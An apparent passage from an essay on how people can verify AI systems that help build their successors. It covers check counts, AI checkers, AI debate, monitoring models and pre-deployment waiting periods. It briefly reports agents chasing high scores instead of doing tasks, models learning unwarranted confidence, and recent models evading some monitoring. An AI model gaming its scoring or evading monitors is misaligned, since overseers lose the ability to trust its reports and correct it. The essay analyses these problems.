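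These errors can pass from one model to the next without any reader believing them, unlike the errors that people and AI pass back and forth through what people write. To catch them, the company would need evidence from another source, such as a laboratory test, a prediction that later events confirm or refute, or people who look up the original records. More copies of the same marker wouldn't help. AI can still mark better than tired or poorly paid people, who also make plenty of mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be ones that every model in the family would mark as correct.

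According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that badly designed scoring can lead agents to pursue high scores instead of doing the task. If confident answers score well, a model could learn to answer more confidently without becoming more accurate. If the company then used that model to score the next one, that model might reward confidence even more.

### Three hundred checks

Zagzebski's case for deferring to an authority rests on the authority's track record, which takes time to build. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that an AI adviser is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the adviser were wrong exactly 1% of the time, the probability of n checks without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So the hospital needs about 300 checks without an error. If it finds one error, it needs about 470 checks in total. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000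 checks without an error.

If a careful check takes half an hour, 300 checks would take one person nearly four weeks. Strictly speaking, the count starts again each time the company replaces the model, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If the question is whether a treatment prevents strokes over five years, the hospital could not complete even one check before the model was obsolete.

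In practice, people usually know something about a new model from earlier ones. If its last five predecessors were reliable and the company built it in much the same way, that is some reason to trust it, just as people trust a new batch of medicine from a good factory. Recursive self-improvement weakens this reason, because AI would be changing how models are built as well as the models themselves. The hospital could also reuse its 300 questions on each new model, which would take an afternoon. But the answers may end up in the training data, and people will ask a better model harder questions than those in the test.

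The 300 checks also need to resemble the questions people will ask later. A chatbot could answer 300 questions about settled science perfectly, and we would still know almost nothing about how it would respond when a city denies that its water contains lead.

### Getting AI to help with the checking

People can't read everything agents produce, so they will need AI to help check it. They don't have to take the checker's word for everything, because it can point to mistakes that they can then see for themselves. Suppose an agent writes a 200-page report on a city's water, and a second AI notes that the table on page 140 includes only samples from taps that residents had flushed. An official can confirm that in a few minutes without trusting either AI.

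A checker that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. One way to test it is to plant mistakes. If officials hide 50 errors in the report and the checker finds 45, it probably misses about a tenth of errors of that kind. If it also finds nine real errors, there is probably about one more that it missed. The method works only for errors like the planted ones, and people can plant only mistakes they have thought of.

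In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another approach, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. It depends on the same division of labour that Mercier sees in human argument. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about stories that the AI systems had read but the judges had not. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. That is encouraging, but the AI systems could quote the story to support their claims. In research on questions nobody has answered yet, there may be no text to quote, and both systems may share the same false assumption.

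OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. IT之家 reports that Kaplan expects separate monitoring models to help catch specific kinds of misconduct if companies improve them along with the models they monitor. But recent models have become better at avoiding some kinds of monitoring. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to monitoring research, but doubts that this research will keep up with everything AI could do for pretraining.

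Narayanan is more hopeful that people will stay involved. He argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that evaluating AI is very hard to automate because it involves deciding which qualities matter as well as measuring them. He expects researchers to move from building AI to evaluating it, much as ships' crews moved from rowing to steering and navigation when ships got engines. He is probably right that people will keep deciding what to aim for as long as they insist on it. Measuring whether a model has met those aims is more likely to be automated, since companies already use AI for that.

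### What an approval is worth

Suppose agents test 200 changes to a training program, none of which makes any difference. Each has a 5% probability of looking like an improvement by chance, so about ten will. The agents summarize these ten apparent successes with accurate graphs, and a manager who has been in the loop throughout approves all ten useless changes. This can easily happen with real agents. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in the speed contest turned out to be random noise once METR checked them carefully.

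The manager could have done better without understanding the program. Asking how many changes the agents had tried would have revealed the problem, and a second test of the ten would probably have eliminated nearly all of them. People who can't judge a result can often still judge how it was produced. They can require agents to choose the test before seeing any results, have a separate team repeat the test, and keep the old version so they can go back to it. Similarly, a mayor who can't check an engineer's calculations for a bridge can ask a second engineer to check them. This works only if the second engineer does the calculations independently instead of relying on the first one's software.

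If the manager does none of this, their approval adds hardly any evidence that the change is safe, though being responsible for it may make them more careful. The power to stop the work is more useful, because a person can pause work they don't understand when something looks wrong. But they have to notice in time and be willing to lose ground to competitors.

To allow some of that time, Anthropic promised in November to wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research into making future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days. People could finish 300 checks in 14 days if they did about 21 a day, but they couldn't settle any question whose answer takes a month to emerge.

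Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps the promise, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. According to IT之家, Kaplan proposes, among other things, stationing outside auditors inside AI companies. Auditors could confirm the dates and examine what the agents did during the wait. To judge whether the model was fit to help build its successor, they would also need the means to test it themselves and enough time to do so before the next model arrived.
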